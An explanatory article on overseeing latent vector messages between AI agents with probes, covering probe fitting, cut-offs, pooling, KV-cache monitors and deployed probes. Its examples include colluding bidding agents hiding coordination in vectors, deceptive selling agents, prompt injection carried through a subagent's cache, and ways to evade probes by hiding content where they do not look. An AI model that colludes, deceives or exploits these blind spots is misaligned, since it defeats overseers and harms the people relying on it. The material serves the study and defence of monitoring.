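# Monitoring latent messages between AI agents with probes instead of translating them into text

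## What is a latent message, and what are the two ways of overseeing one?

A latent message is a vector, or a set of vectors, that one AI agent passes to another in place of text. The agents here are language models to which a developer has given a role, instructions and often some tools. Several of them may share a task, with one drafting a plan, another criticising it and a third writing the code. Most such systems communicate in ordinary sentences, so people can read the transcript to check what happened. Over the past few years, researchers have built systems in which the sender instead passes on the vectors from which it would have written the sentences. This can save time and money, but it leaves a human overseer with nothing to read. The overseer can either try to translate the vectors into text or train a small classifier, called a probe, that scores the vectors directly.

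### Tokens, hidden states and the KV cache

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into an embedding, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. After each layer the model holds a new vector for every token. This is the token's hidden state at that layer, and it mixes information about the token with information from the text before it. From the last layer's hidden state at the latest position, $h_t$, the model computes a probability for every possible next token:

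$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(h_t W_{\text{out}})$$

The matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

Picking a token discards a lot of information. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of the field, Liu (2026) estimates that a single token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while the hidden state behind it has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. The chosen token doesn't show which alternatives the model weighed or how close they came. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of vectors, since a text message has many tokens and raw capacity is very different from usable information, as Liu also points out.

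A model uses attention to draw on earlier text. Each layer compares the current token with stored "keys" for the earlier tokens and blends in the matching "values". The store of keys and values is the KV cache, and it lets the model continue without reprocessing its context. The model fills the cache in one pass over the prompt (prefill), then adds an entry for each token it generates (decode). The cache can take up a lot of memory. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) reports an 84 GB cache for a context of 128,000 tokens in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, whose parameters take up about 140 GB.

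### What agents pass to each other

Embeddings are the lightest of the three carriers in use. In CIPHER, an early method that Liu describes, the sender computes its next-token probabilities as usual, but instead of picking a token, it averages the embeddings of every token in its vocabulary, weighted by those probabilities. If two tokens are both likely, the resulting vector contains some of each.

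Hidden states carry more, because they reflect the computation the sender has done on its context. Some methods send a single vector, taken from the last token at a middle layer, and add it to the receiver's hidden state. Others send a sequence of vectors. *Interlat*, the system in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), passes a hidden state for each step of the sender's output, and its developers also train the sender to compress that sequence into a shorter one.

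The KV cache is the largest kind of latent message. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which agents pass KV caches to one another and only the last agent writes an answer in text. The first agent reads the question and its instructions, then runs for a set number of steps, up to 80 in the experiments, feeding its last hidden state back in as the next input at each step. The system then copies the agent's KV cache from every layer and places it in front of the second agent's cache, so that the second agent can attend to everything the first one read or computed. An overseer checking a cache therefore has far more material to examine than a single vector.

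For a single vector, Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, give a compact formula for the handoff. Let $h_s$ be the sender's hidden state at its last token. A transformation turns it into $\ell_s$, a vector of the same length as the receiver's embeddings, and the receiver takes as its input

$$E_{\text{recv}} = [\,E(x_{\text{recv}});\ \ell_s;\ E(x_a)\,]$$

Here $E$ converts tokens into the receiver's embeddings, $x_{\text{recv}}$ is the receiver's prompt, $x_a$ is a candidate action such as a bid, and the semicolons join the pieces end to end. If the prompt has 200 tokens and the action has five, the receiver processes 206 vectors, 205 of which stand for tokens that a person can read. The remaining vector doesn't correspond to any token, but later positions can attend to it in every layer, so it can change how likely the receiver is to take each action.

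### Links between different models

Two copies of one model organise their vectors the same way, so the sender's output needs little or no conversion. LatentMAS converts it with one fixed matrix, which Zou and colleagues compute from the model's own embedding tables without training. Different models may have vectors of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the same numbers can mean different things. To connect different models, developers need a link, a trained mapping that turns the sender's vectors into a form the receiver can use.

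One way to train a link is to optimize it for correct answers from the receiver. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer, 2026) defines the link as a function $f_\theta$ that turns the sender's hidden states for a query $q$ into an input $z = f_\theta(h_s(q))$. The receiver answers from $q$ and $z$ together. Training freezes both models and changes only the link's parameters $\theta$ to make the correct answers to the training questions more probable. This objective does not require $z$ to resemble the embedding of any real sentence.

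The other way is to fit the link by imitation, so that its output matches what the receiver would have computed from the same text. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (Heo, Shafipour and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) does this with plain linear regression on 500 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, a single layer of the smaller model accounts for 56% of the variance in the larger model's keys and 32% in its values. Using several source layers raises these figures to 79% and 65%. The more important test is how accurately the receiver answers when it works from a mapped cache. It kept 73–98% of its normal accuracy on four of six model pairs. On the other two, both from the Ministral family, it kept 42–44%, and only 11–15% after correcting for guessing. In all six pairs, the two models came from the same family.

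Latent messages can also link models from different families, though the results are more limited. *J-Comm* (2026) reports a test with a Qwen sender and a Llama receiver on 198 hard science questions. The pair averaged 75 correct answers with latent messages and 73 with text.

### Why developers want this, and where it stands

Latent messages are attractive because they can save tokens and time. With text, the sender has to generate a message token by token and the receiver has to process it again. Zou and colleagues report that LatentMAS produced 70.8–83.7% fewer output tokens than agents that talk in text and finished 4 to 4.3 times faster, with accuracy up to 14.6% higher than that of the systems they compared it with. Huzaifa and colleagues measured smaller savings with trained links. Across three arrangements of agents, tokens fell by 30–53% and running time by 20–60%. The savings were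 largest when two expert models fed a summariser, where a run went from 1,123 tokens to 532 and from 8.44 seconds to 3.34.

These figures cannot be compared directly because the models, hardware and baselines differ, and Liu warns against ranking methods by them. According to Liu, a latent transfer saves time only if the time saved on generating and rereading exceeds the time needed to set up the transfer and to move, convert and insert the data. An 84 GB cache takes 8.4 seconds to cross a connection of 10 GB per second, so moving it makes sense only if rereading the context would take longer. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) also argues that a better accuracy score does not by itself show that the receiver got any information from the message.

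How much of this is in use in late 2026 depends on whether it involves one model or two. Within a single model, moving caches is routine. *Disaggregated Inference at Scale with PyTorch & vLLM* (2025), from the PyTorch and vLLM teams at Meta, describes running prefill and decode on separate machines, and sending the cache between them, for large-scale Meta traffic. vLLM is a widely used open-source program for serving language models. *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM* (Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard vLLM feature that saves caches to memory or disk and shares them between machines. Most of this traffic is caches being reused to avoid recomputation, which Liu distinguishes from latent messages that agents exchange in order to collaborate. The difference matters to an overseer because a cache computed from a prompt has a readable prompt behind it, while the silent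 steps in LatentMAS never had a text version.

Latent messages between different models are mostly confined to research. Of the eighteen works that Liu reviewed up to July 2026, twelve assume the same model at both ends. The methods also require access to the models' internals, so in practice they work only with open-weight models or a company's own. Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent-in-the-Middle* that cache conversion between models is only starting to appear as a hosted service. Model design may slow adoption further. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) found that, of the seven open-weight families with the most-downloaded models, all except Meta's had dropped the plain KV cache in their newest model within a year. The newest DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen models each combine two or three kinds of stored state, and a link between models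 has to convert every kind.

### What a transcript leaves out

Kaur and colleagues illustrate the problem with an auction. Bidding agents post public messages that consist of the word "bid", an item and an amount, and the highest bid wins. Suppose two bidders belong to a cartel that wants prices low. The first uses the handoff described above to pass the second a vector that leads it to bid close to the starting price. The log records the bid but not the vector, and an honest bidder with little interest in the item would have posted the same message.

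To do better, the overseer needs the vector itself, which usually means running the platform on which the agents meet. The overseer can then probe the vector or translate it. A probe is a small, usually linear classifier that turns the vector into a score for one property, such as 0.9 for "collusion", without revealing what the message said. Translation produces a natural-language account of what the vector contains, such as "keep the bid at the minimum", typically using another language model trained for the purpose. Translation can reveal things that nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe measures only a property chosen in advance. But somebody has to judge the translated text, and it can be wrong.

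A probe can score the message itself, the sender's hidden states before the message is sent, or the receiver's hidden states after it arrives. A good result in one place does not guarantee a good result in the others, because the link may rearrange the vector and the receiver may make little use of it.

Overseers mostly look for three kinds of content:

- Deception: an agent conveys something that its own information contradicts, in a way that would mislead the receiver or a human. A selling agent that has a failed inspection report in its context and passes on "inspected and sound" is deceiving the buyer.
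- Collusion: two or more agents coordinate towards a shared end that the rules, or the people they work for, forbid, and keep the coordination out of view. The bidding cartel is an example.
- Off-task content: the message carries material, above all instructions, that does not belong to the job. Baser and colleagues describe a coding assistant that sends a cheaper subagent to read a web page. If somebody has planted an instruction in the page, the subagent's cache can carry it back to the main agent, which never processes the page itself.

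The categories overlap. The cartel also deceives the auctioneer, and a planted instruction may tell an agent to lie.

### How to read the scores

Suppose a probe gives each of nine messages a score between 0 and 1. The four collusive messages get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the five ordinary ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad message scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. For example, four bad and five good messages make 20 pairs. If the bad message scores higher in 17 of them, the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

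An AUROC measures how well the probe ranks collusive messages above ordinary ones, but an overseer who has to raise alarms also needs a cut-off. If every message scoring above 0.5 triggers an alarm, the probe catches three of the four collusive messages, a recall of 75%. It also flags one of the five ordinary ones, a false-positive rate of 20%. Raising the cut-off to 0.75 removes the false alarm but lowers recall to 50%.

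Even a low false-positive rate can produce too many false alarms for an overseer to handle when bad messages are rare. Suppose a platform carries 10,000 messages a day, 20 of them collusive, and its probe has a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The probe catches 15 collusive messages and flags about 100 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in eight is real. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common collusive messages are.

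## How does a probe score a message it does not read?

A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weights come from examples that somebody has already sorted into harmless and bad, and at no point does the vector become words. For a latent message $x$ made up of $d$ numbers, the score is

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

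Researchers call the weights $w$ a direction because the score rises as $x$ moves in that direction. The bias $b$ shifts every score by the same amount. To build a probe, a developer collects labelled messages and picks a layer of the model to take vectors from. If a message has several vectors, the developer pools them. The developer then fits $w$ and $b$ and sets the score above which the probe raises an alarm.

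### Fitting the direction

The simplest way to find $w$ is to average the harmless vectors, average the bad ones and subtract. This is the difference of means, and a natural cut-off $\theta$ lies halfway between the two averages:

$$w = \mu_{\text{bad}} - \mu_{\text{ok}}, \qquad \theta = w \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_{\text{bad}} + \mu_{\text{ok}})$$

Suppose each message has three numbers. The harmless mean is (1, 0, 2) and the bad mean is (3, 1, 2), so their difference is $w$ = (2, 1, 0). With no bias, the harmless mean scores 2 and the bad mean scores 7, so the midpoint is 4.5. A new message (2.5, 0.5, 7) scores 5 + 0.5 + 0 = 5.5, which is above the midpoint, so the probe flags it. The message's third number is far from the 2 that is typical of both groups, but it does not affect the score because its weight is zero. An attacker could therefore hide something there.

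Logistic regression, the other common method, turns the score into a probability:

$$p(\text{bad} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the loss as small as possible over all labelled messages, where $y_i$ is 1 for a bad message and 0 for a harmless one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

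A bad message that the probe gives a 0.9 probability of being bad adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one given a probability of 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the fit. With the weights from the example and a bias of −4.5, the new message gets a probability of $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.73.

The two methods can disagree because the difference of means uses only the averages, while logistic regression can give less weight to a number whose average differs between the groups but which varies widely within each. That flexibility also makes it easier for logistic regression to memorise the training set, since a real vector may have more numbers than there are examples. Developers therefore penalise large weights and test the probe on messages that were not used to fit it.

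### The examples and the layer

The labelled examples determine what the probe measures. If all the bad messages are about auctions and all the harmless ones are about the weather, the probe will mostly detect auctions. Ni and Lao (2026), in *AnchorKV*, guarded against this by pairing harmful requests with harmless rewrites of the same form. For example, they rewrote a request for a script that exploits security holes as a request for a script that finds and fixes them.

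Labels for latent messages usually come from the conditions under which the messages were produced, such as whether the sender was instructed to collude. This is convenient, but the probe may learn to detect only the instruction rather than collusion itself.

Developers find the best layer for a probe by experiment. Ni and Lao fitted a separate direction at each of eight layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared them on requests they had set aside. The AUROC was 0.815 at layer 4, at least 0.98 from layer 12 to layer 22, and 0.945 at layer 30. Middle layers are a common choice for this reason, though some developers use every layer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic joined the hidden states from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one long vector, and found that probes using fewer layers let more attacks through.

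With latent messages, the method of communication may determine which layer to probe. If the sender passes on a single vector from one layer, a probe on the message can use only that layer.

### From many vectors to one score

Many latent messages contain one vector per position, but the overseer needs one verdict per message. Averaging the scores across positions works when the whole message is suspicious but fails when the bad part is short. With the probe from the example, if ten of a message's 1,000 positions score 8 and the rest score 2, the average is 2.06, well below the cut-off of 4.5.

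Taking the highest score solves this problem but creates another, because a single stray position can now set off an alarm. A compromise is to keep a running average and take its highest value:

$$e_j = \alpha\, s_j + (1-\alpha)\, e_{j-1}$$

If $\alpha$ = 0.5 and a run of positions have each scored 2, a single score of 6 raises the running average to 4, which is below the cut-off. A second 6 in a row raises it to 5 and triggers the alarm.

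An attention probe learns how much each position should count. For position $j$ with vector $x_j$, it uses one set of learned weights $q$ to decide importance and another, $v$, to produce the score:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot x_j}\,(v \cdot x_j)}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot x_j}}$$

The choice of method can matter more than any other design decision. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared methods for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks from the hidden states that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash computes from users' prompts. They trained the probes only on short prompts, but in the test they buried some of the requests in very long prompts padded with code.

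| How the probe combines positions | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The results for plain linear probes may be somewhat pessimistic. On twelve other datasets, linear probes trained with the same code had a median AUROC of 0.81, against 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression, and Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to settings tuned for larger probes. But the attention probe also missed most of the long attacks, so dilution is a real problem. A long KV cache has the same problem, since an instruction picked up from one web page may occupy a small part of it.

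Cunningham and colleagues faced a related problem during training, because their labels covered whole conversations but the probe had to score every token so that it could stop a harmful answer midway. A harmful conversation may begin innocently, so labeling all of its tokens harmful would train the probe on wrong labels. They averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave each position a weight in the loss that grew exponentially with its averaged score. Positions with low averaged scores then had almost no effect on training, and confident false alarms in harmless conversations were penalized heavily.

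### Setting the cut-off

A cut-off of zero can miss harmful requests. Ni and Lao found that harmful requests had a median score of about −0.66 and harmless ones about −1.32, so flagging only positive scores would have caught neither group. They attribute the offset to components that all the vectors at that layer share. They set their cut-off at the midpoint between the medians, about −0.99.

A midpoint cut-off treats false alarms and missed attacks alike, which is unsuitable when bad messages are rare. Developers can score a fresh batch of harmless messages and set the cut-off so that only a tolerable share exceeds it. A strict limit requires a large batch, because at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, only five of 10,000 harmless messages exceed the cut-off. Kramár and colleagues instead minimised a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed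 attack. False alarms on legitimate security questions counted less than either, because the developers could accept a few of them.

A cut-off can stop working even if the probe still ranks messages well. If a change in the agents' prompts lowers every score in the three-number example by 3, the AUROC stays the same, but the average score of the bad messages falls from 7 to 4, below the cut-off. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) probes the hidden states of agents that talk in text. It cites a follow-up study in which the agents knew about the monitoring. The probes in that study mostly kept their ranking ability, but recall at a fixed cut-off sometimes dropped sharply.

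Long exchanges also multiply the chances of a false alarm. At a rate of 1% per message, a harmless exchange of 100 messages has a 63% chance of at least one, assuming the errors are independent. Rose and colleagues describe a remedy from statistics. For each new score $s_i$, the overseer works out how much more likely that score is under collusion than without it, and multiplies the ratios together as the exchange goes on:

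$$\Lambda_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \frac{p_{\text{collusion}}(s_i)}{p_{\text{ordinary}}(s_i)}$$

If there is no collusion, the chance that $\Lambda_t$ ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Setting the alarm at 100 therefore keeps the false-positive rate at or below 1% for an entire exchange of any length. This guarantee depends on knowing how ordinary scores are distributed. The test also usually needs more messages to confirm collusion than a test whose length is fixed in advance.

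### What changes for a KV cache

A KV cache doesn't fit the formula for a single vector, because it is far larger and its length varies. Each layer also divides its keys and values among several attention heads. The Llama model that Ni and Lao used has 32 layers with eight key-value heads each, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers for every token. Each token therefore adds 65,536 numbers to the cache, and a 1,000-token cache holds about 65.5 million.

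Ni and Lao reduced this to a fixed size by keeping only the keys from one layer and averaging them over all tokens, separately for each head. That leaves 1,024 numbers. They then took the difference of means within each head, scaled it to length one and averaged the scores from the $H$ heads:

$$s = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \bar{K}^{(h)} \cdot \hat{v}^{(h)}$$

Here $\bar{K}^{(h)}$ is the averaged key for head $h$ and $\hat{v}^{(h)}$ is the scaled direction. At layer 15, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.996 on 104 harmful and 104 harmless held-out requests. These were prompts to a single model, so the result shows that keys can carry information about whether a request is harmful, but not that the method works on messages between agents.

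The reduction leaves out a lot, including the values in the stored cache, so someone who altered only those would not change the score of a probe on the keys. Token position also complicates scoring, because Llama rotates each key by an angle that depends on it before using the key for attention. Ni and Lao captured the keys before this rotation, but serving software often stores them after it. A platform that intercepts such a cache would have to undo the rotation or train the probe on rotated keys.

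Averaging over the whole cache can also hide an attack that alters only a few entries. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, studied specialist agents that pass their KV caches to a coordinator. Each cache contained entries for the specialist's prompt and for five silent steps of computation, and the attacks on the stored state altered only the silent-step entries. In a cache with 500 entries, those five would contribute 1% of the average. Brito and Baquero's check for unusual magnitudes measures the silent steps separately. A supervised probe could do the same if the software recorded where the prompt ends.

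### Sender, message or receiver

A probe on the sender's hidden state can run before the message leaves, and one probe can serve every receiver the sender talks to. But the sender's state holds much more than the sender passes on. For example, a probe trained to detect knowledge of a defect would react to a selling agent with a failed inspection report in its context, even if the agent honestly reports the failure. The sender's state also doesn't reflect later changes to the message.

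A probe on the message in transit scores exactly what the sender delivers. If both agents run the same model and the message is an unmodified hidden state, a probe fitted on the sender may also work on the message. If the message passes through a trained link, that probe usually won't work, so the developer has to fit one on the link's output and refit it whenever the link changes. Four different models that all communicate with one another have twelve directed links, and each may need its own probe.

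A probe on the receiver measures the message's effect after the receiver takes it in. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026) reports the closest experiment, although a single model is both sender and receiver. The attack enters a conversation through an image, and the probe scores the resulting difference in the model's hidden state at a later turn, just before the model replies. The test masks the other routes, so only the retained cache can carry the difference. The probe's AUROC was 0.91 over 788 conversations.

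In each of that experiment's 20 rounds, the researchers used 19 images to select the layer and position, then tested the probe on the one left out. They chose layer 28 of 36 in 17 rounds. Testing on an image not used for the selection is more careful than trying every layer on the test images and reporting the best score, which would be partly due to luck.

The receiver's state mixes the message with the receiver's own prompt, so a high score is harder to attribute to the message. The receiver has also processed the message by the time the probe scores that state, so the overseer has to act before the agent bids, pays or runs a command. Kaur and colleagues' auction monitor combines two placements by joining the sender's vector and a vector from the receiver into one input.

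### Supervised probes and neutral-only monitors

All the probes described so far need examples of bad messages. Kaur and colleagues consider this a brittle foundation for a main defence, because the probe learns the attacks in its training data and a future code may look nothing like them. The first stage of their monitor uses only ordinary messages. For each of the $m$ numbers in a vector, it records the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ among those messages, then measures how far a new message departs from them:

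$$S(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(\frac{x_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

Suppose harmless messages in the earlier example follow a normal distribution around (1, 0, 2), with a standard deviation of 1 in each number. The message (2.5, 0.5, 7) scores 9.2, nearly all of it from the third number, which the supervised probe ignored. The average bad message, (3, 1, 2), scores only 1.7. About 5% of harmless messages score above 2.6, so a cut-off there would flag the first message but miss the average bad one.

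The two kinds of monitor therefore make different errors. A supervised probe misses attacks outside the direction it learned and raises false alarms on innocent messages that resemble the bad examples. In the comparison by Kramár and colleagues, the linear probe with the highest running average flagged 17% of short, legitimate security questions but only 1% of ordinary short prompts. Bad messages that stay within the normal range get past a neutral-only monitor, which also raises false alarms on unusual but honest messages. Brito and Baquero point out that an honest specialist may stand out because it has evidence that nobody else has.

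A neutral-only monitor needs no attack labels, but someone still has to check that the training messages are clean. If a cartel was already active when the platform collected them, the monitor will treat the cartel's signals as normal. The data must also cover the range of legitimate work. Kaur and colleagues compute separate means for each combination of prompt, objective and task, and use overall means where they have too few examples.

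The first stage's cut-off is the 95th percentile of ordinary messages, so this stage alone would flag about 500 of 10,000 harmless messages a day. The auction monitor therefore runs further tests before raising an alarm. Supervised probes suit attacks that the overseer can already reproduce. A neutral-only monitor is worth adding for other attacks if the platform can check the monitor's alarms without much effort.

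### Who can run a probe, and what they must keep

The company that hosts the models is in the best position to run probes, because it has access to every layer and the models compute the vectors anyway. A platform that only brokers messages can probe what passes through it, but it can't inspect the hidden states of agents running elsewhere. Kaur and colleagues expect real platforms to have both agents they host, which they can access fully, and agents hosted elsewhere, for which they control little more than the instructions. Someone who uses a model through an ordinary text interface never receives the vectors, so they can't probe them.

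A probe's score is of little use unless it can be connected to what happened next. For each monitored interaction, Kaur and colleagues store the sender's and receiver's hidden states, the latent message, the receiver's scores for each possible action, and task details. A shared identifier links this record to the public action. Matching by time would be unreliable because two messages may arrive moments before the same bid.

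Brito and Baquero measured an average of about 279 MB of cache per question, so storing the caches for 10,000 questions a day would take about 2.8 TB daily. Most overseers will have to keep less. Pooled vectors take up a few kilobytes, and some probes need no stored vectors. Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe can update its score at each token from two saved numbers per head, the current weighted average and the logarithm of the sum of the weights. The developer can then discard the vectors, but will have nothing left to score if they later train a better probe or need to investigate an incident. Keeping the vectors is also risky, because researchers have reconstructed private text from stored embeddings and hidden states.

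### Probes in deployed systems

By early 2026, two large developers had reported running probes on real traffic. Both systems monitor conversations between people and a model, so they are evidence about the engineering rather than about latent messages. The Google DeepMind team says its findings informed the probes that now guard public versions of Gemini against misuse for cyberattacks. Cunningham and colleagues ran theirs alongside live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, to detect exchanges involving help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

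Neither team recommends relying on a probe alone. At Anthropic, the probe scored every conversation and escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a language model trained to judge the text. The system then combined the two scores with nearly equal weights and flagged 0.05% of traffic. Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error by sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the error bars were wide. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) proposes a simpler version, which rejects inputs that score above a cut-off and sends those in a middle band for review.

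These arrangements work because a probe needs little computation and makes different errors from a text classifier. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. They also found that the probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. *Activation Monitoring* had earlier reported that the two methods' errors were uncorrelated.

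With latent messages, the first stage of this design can stay much the same, but the second stage has no text to judge. The overseer would have to either translate the flagged message or rerun the interaction with the message blocked or replaced by an ordinary one and see whether the receiver behaves differently.

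## What do latent messages contain, and does the receiver use it?

Probes can read much of what latent messages contain, but the receiver may use little of it. In tests from 2026, probes identified the type of task and the sending agent's role almost perfectly. When researchers replaced the message for one question with the message for another, the receiver's accuracy often stayed the same, but it changed sharply when the receiver needed a fact that only the sender had.

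### What a probe can read

*What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* (ICML 2026) examines four agents that pass hidden states to one another while working on mathematics, multiple-choice science and programming problems. The hidden states for different tasks were almost perfectly linearly separable, so a linear probe can nearly always tell a maths problem from a programming one. This is a useful starting point for detecting off-task content. Probes also identified each agent's role with near-perfect accuracy.

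Neither result shows that the agents passed each other anything useful. A planner and a critic have different instructions, and a maths question has little in common with a programming one, so the hidden states would differ even if the agents shared nothing useful. Probes could also detect whether an answer was right, best at the middle layers, but the signal was just as strong in a single agent working alone, so it comes from the underlying model rather than from collaboration. The agents' hidden states also contained largely the same information.

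The vectors effectively varied along only a small share of the available directions. This could help a neutral-only monitor, because a signal along one of the other directions should stand out. But a monitor that checks each number separately, like the first stage of Kaur and colleagues' auction monitor, could miss it. For example, if two numbers each range from −1 to 1 but always nearly match, the pair (1, −1) is highly unusual even though each number is in its normal range.

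Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, tested for finer detail. They ran LatentMAS on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A planner, a critic and a refiner each took 20 silent steps before a final agent wrote the answer. They trained logistic-regression probes to identify each science question's field (physics, chemistry or biology) and its narrower subfield. The table gives the probes' macro-F1 for the planner, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and counts every category equally. A perfect probe scores 100, and a probe given only zeros as input scored 22 for field and 6 for subfield.

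| Vectors probed | Field, 4B | Field, 8B | Subfield, 4B | Subfield, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent agent, first state | 85.7 | 89.0 | 43.8 | 47.1 |
| Latent agent, 20 states | 79.4 | 61.8 | 25.8 | 22.6 |
| Agent writing text, first state | 90.2 | 89.0 | 46.3 | 43.7 |
| Agent writing text, 20 states | 94.5 | 94.7 | 50.4 | 62.1 |

The first latent state comes from the end of the prompt, before any silent step, and is about as readable as its text counterpart. Adding the later states, for a total of 20, makes the probe worse. The information is still there, since the 20 states include the first one, although Yang and colleagues describe the drop as information fading. The later states add little that a linear probe can use and make the useful part harder to find. The larger input alone doesn't explain the drop, since the same number of states from an agent writing text improved the score.

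### Why readable information can go unused

Research on agents that develop their own signals has long separated two questions: whether a message depends on what the sender knows, and whether the receiver's behaviour depends on the message. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* applies this distinction to latent messages. A probe addresses only the first question.

A message can contain information that the receiver doesn't use, because a developer fits the probe's weights to find one property, while the receiver processes the message with its own weights. The probe in the earlier three-number example had weights (2, 1, 0), so it ignored the third number. If the receiver's choice depends only on that number, the probe can sort messages perfectly by a property that has no effect on the choice. In a real model, the receiver's attention may give almost no weight to the positions that hold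 the information. The receiver may also have the information already. For example, a probe may be able to read "physics" from a vector, but the vector adds nothing if the physics question is in the receiver's own prompt.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the vectors helped by replacing them with zeros, while keeping their positions and the earlier agents' prompts. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 72.9% to 78.9% with the 4B model and from 64.2% to 82.6% with the 8B model. The readable information about the field evidently did not help much.

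But the vectors did affect the receiver by making its answers worse. With the 8B model, the main cause was the fixed matrix that LatentMAS uses to convert hidden states into inputs. Removing the matrix brought accuracy back up to 81.5%. With the 4B model, the matrix changes almost nothing, yet accuracy still fell from 79.5% with one silent step to 64.3% with 80 steps. A message can therefore affect a receiver without helping it, and an overseer has to care about any effect.

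*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS*, another ICML 2026 study, also found that removing the transfer between agents did not hurt performance on mathematics and science. In programming, however, it found that latent collaboration beat a single agent, whereas Yang and colleagues found that latent collaboration did much worse and produced many more outputs that were not valid code.

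### Swapping one question's message for another's

To find out whether the receiver uses a message's content, researchers give it a message that the sender produced for a different question. They keep the receiver's prompt, model and settings the same. Blocking the message is a weaker test, because any well-formed message might help or disturb the receiver regardless of content. Comparing all three conditions separates the two effects. If $U$ is the receiver's average accuracy, then

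$$U_{\text{own}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{own}} - U_{\text{other}})$$

The first term on the right is the effect of receiving some message, and the second is the effect of receiving the correct one. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, from July 2026, measured both on LatentMAS with 40 silent steps. Each question got four substitute messages of similar length. The benchmarks were GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). The table gives the results in percentage points.

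| Benchmark and model | Questions | Total effect | Effect of some message | Effect of the right message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

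On GSM8K, receiving any message hurt the 4B model's performance, but receiving the right message, the one for the same question, helped it, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, more than half of the 4B model's improvement remained when the message came from another question. The effect of the right message was clearly above zero only for the 4B model on GSM8K and MATH-500. With 40 to 100 questions per test, the other results do not rule out modest effects in either direction.

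The audit also compared the receiver's probabilities for its first output token under the different messages. Sometimes these probabilities shifted a lot with no gain in accuracy, and some gains came with very small shifts. An overseer who tracks only task scores could therefore miss a change in the receiver's behaviour.

### When the receiver needs the message

The July results come from questions that the receiver could attempt alone. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, compared such questions with ones the receiver could not attempt alone. In August they published an audit in which the sender saw four newly invented pairings of names and code words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. Only the sender's KV cache could supply the answer. Each condition had 500 questions and was repeated with three random seeds, or five on the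 standard benchmarks.

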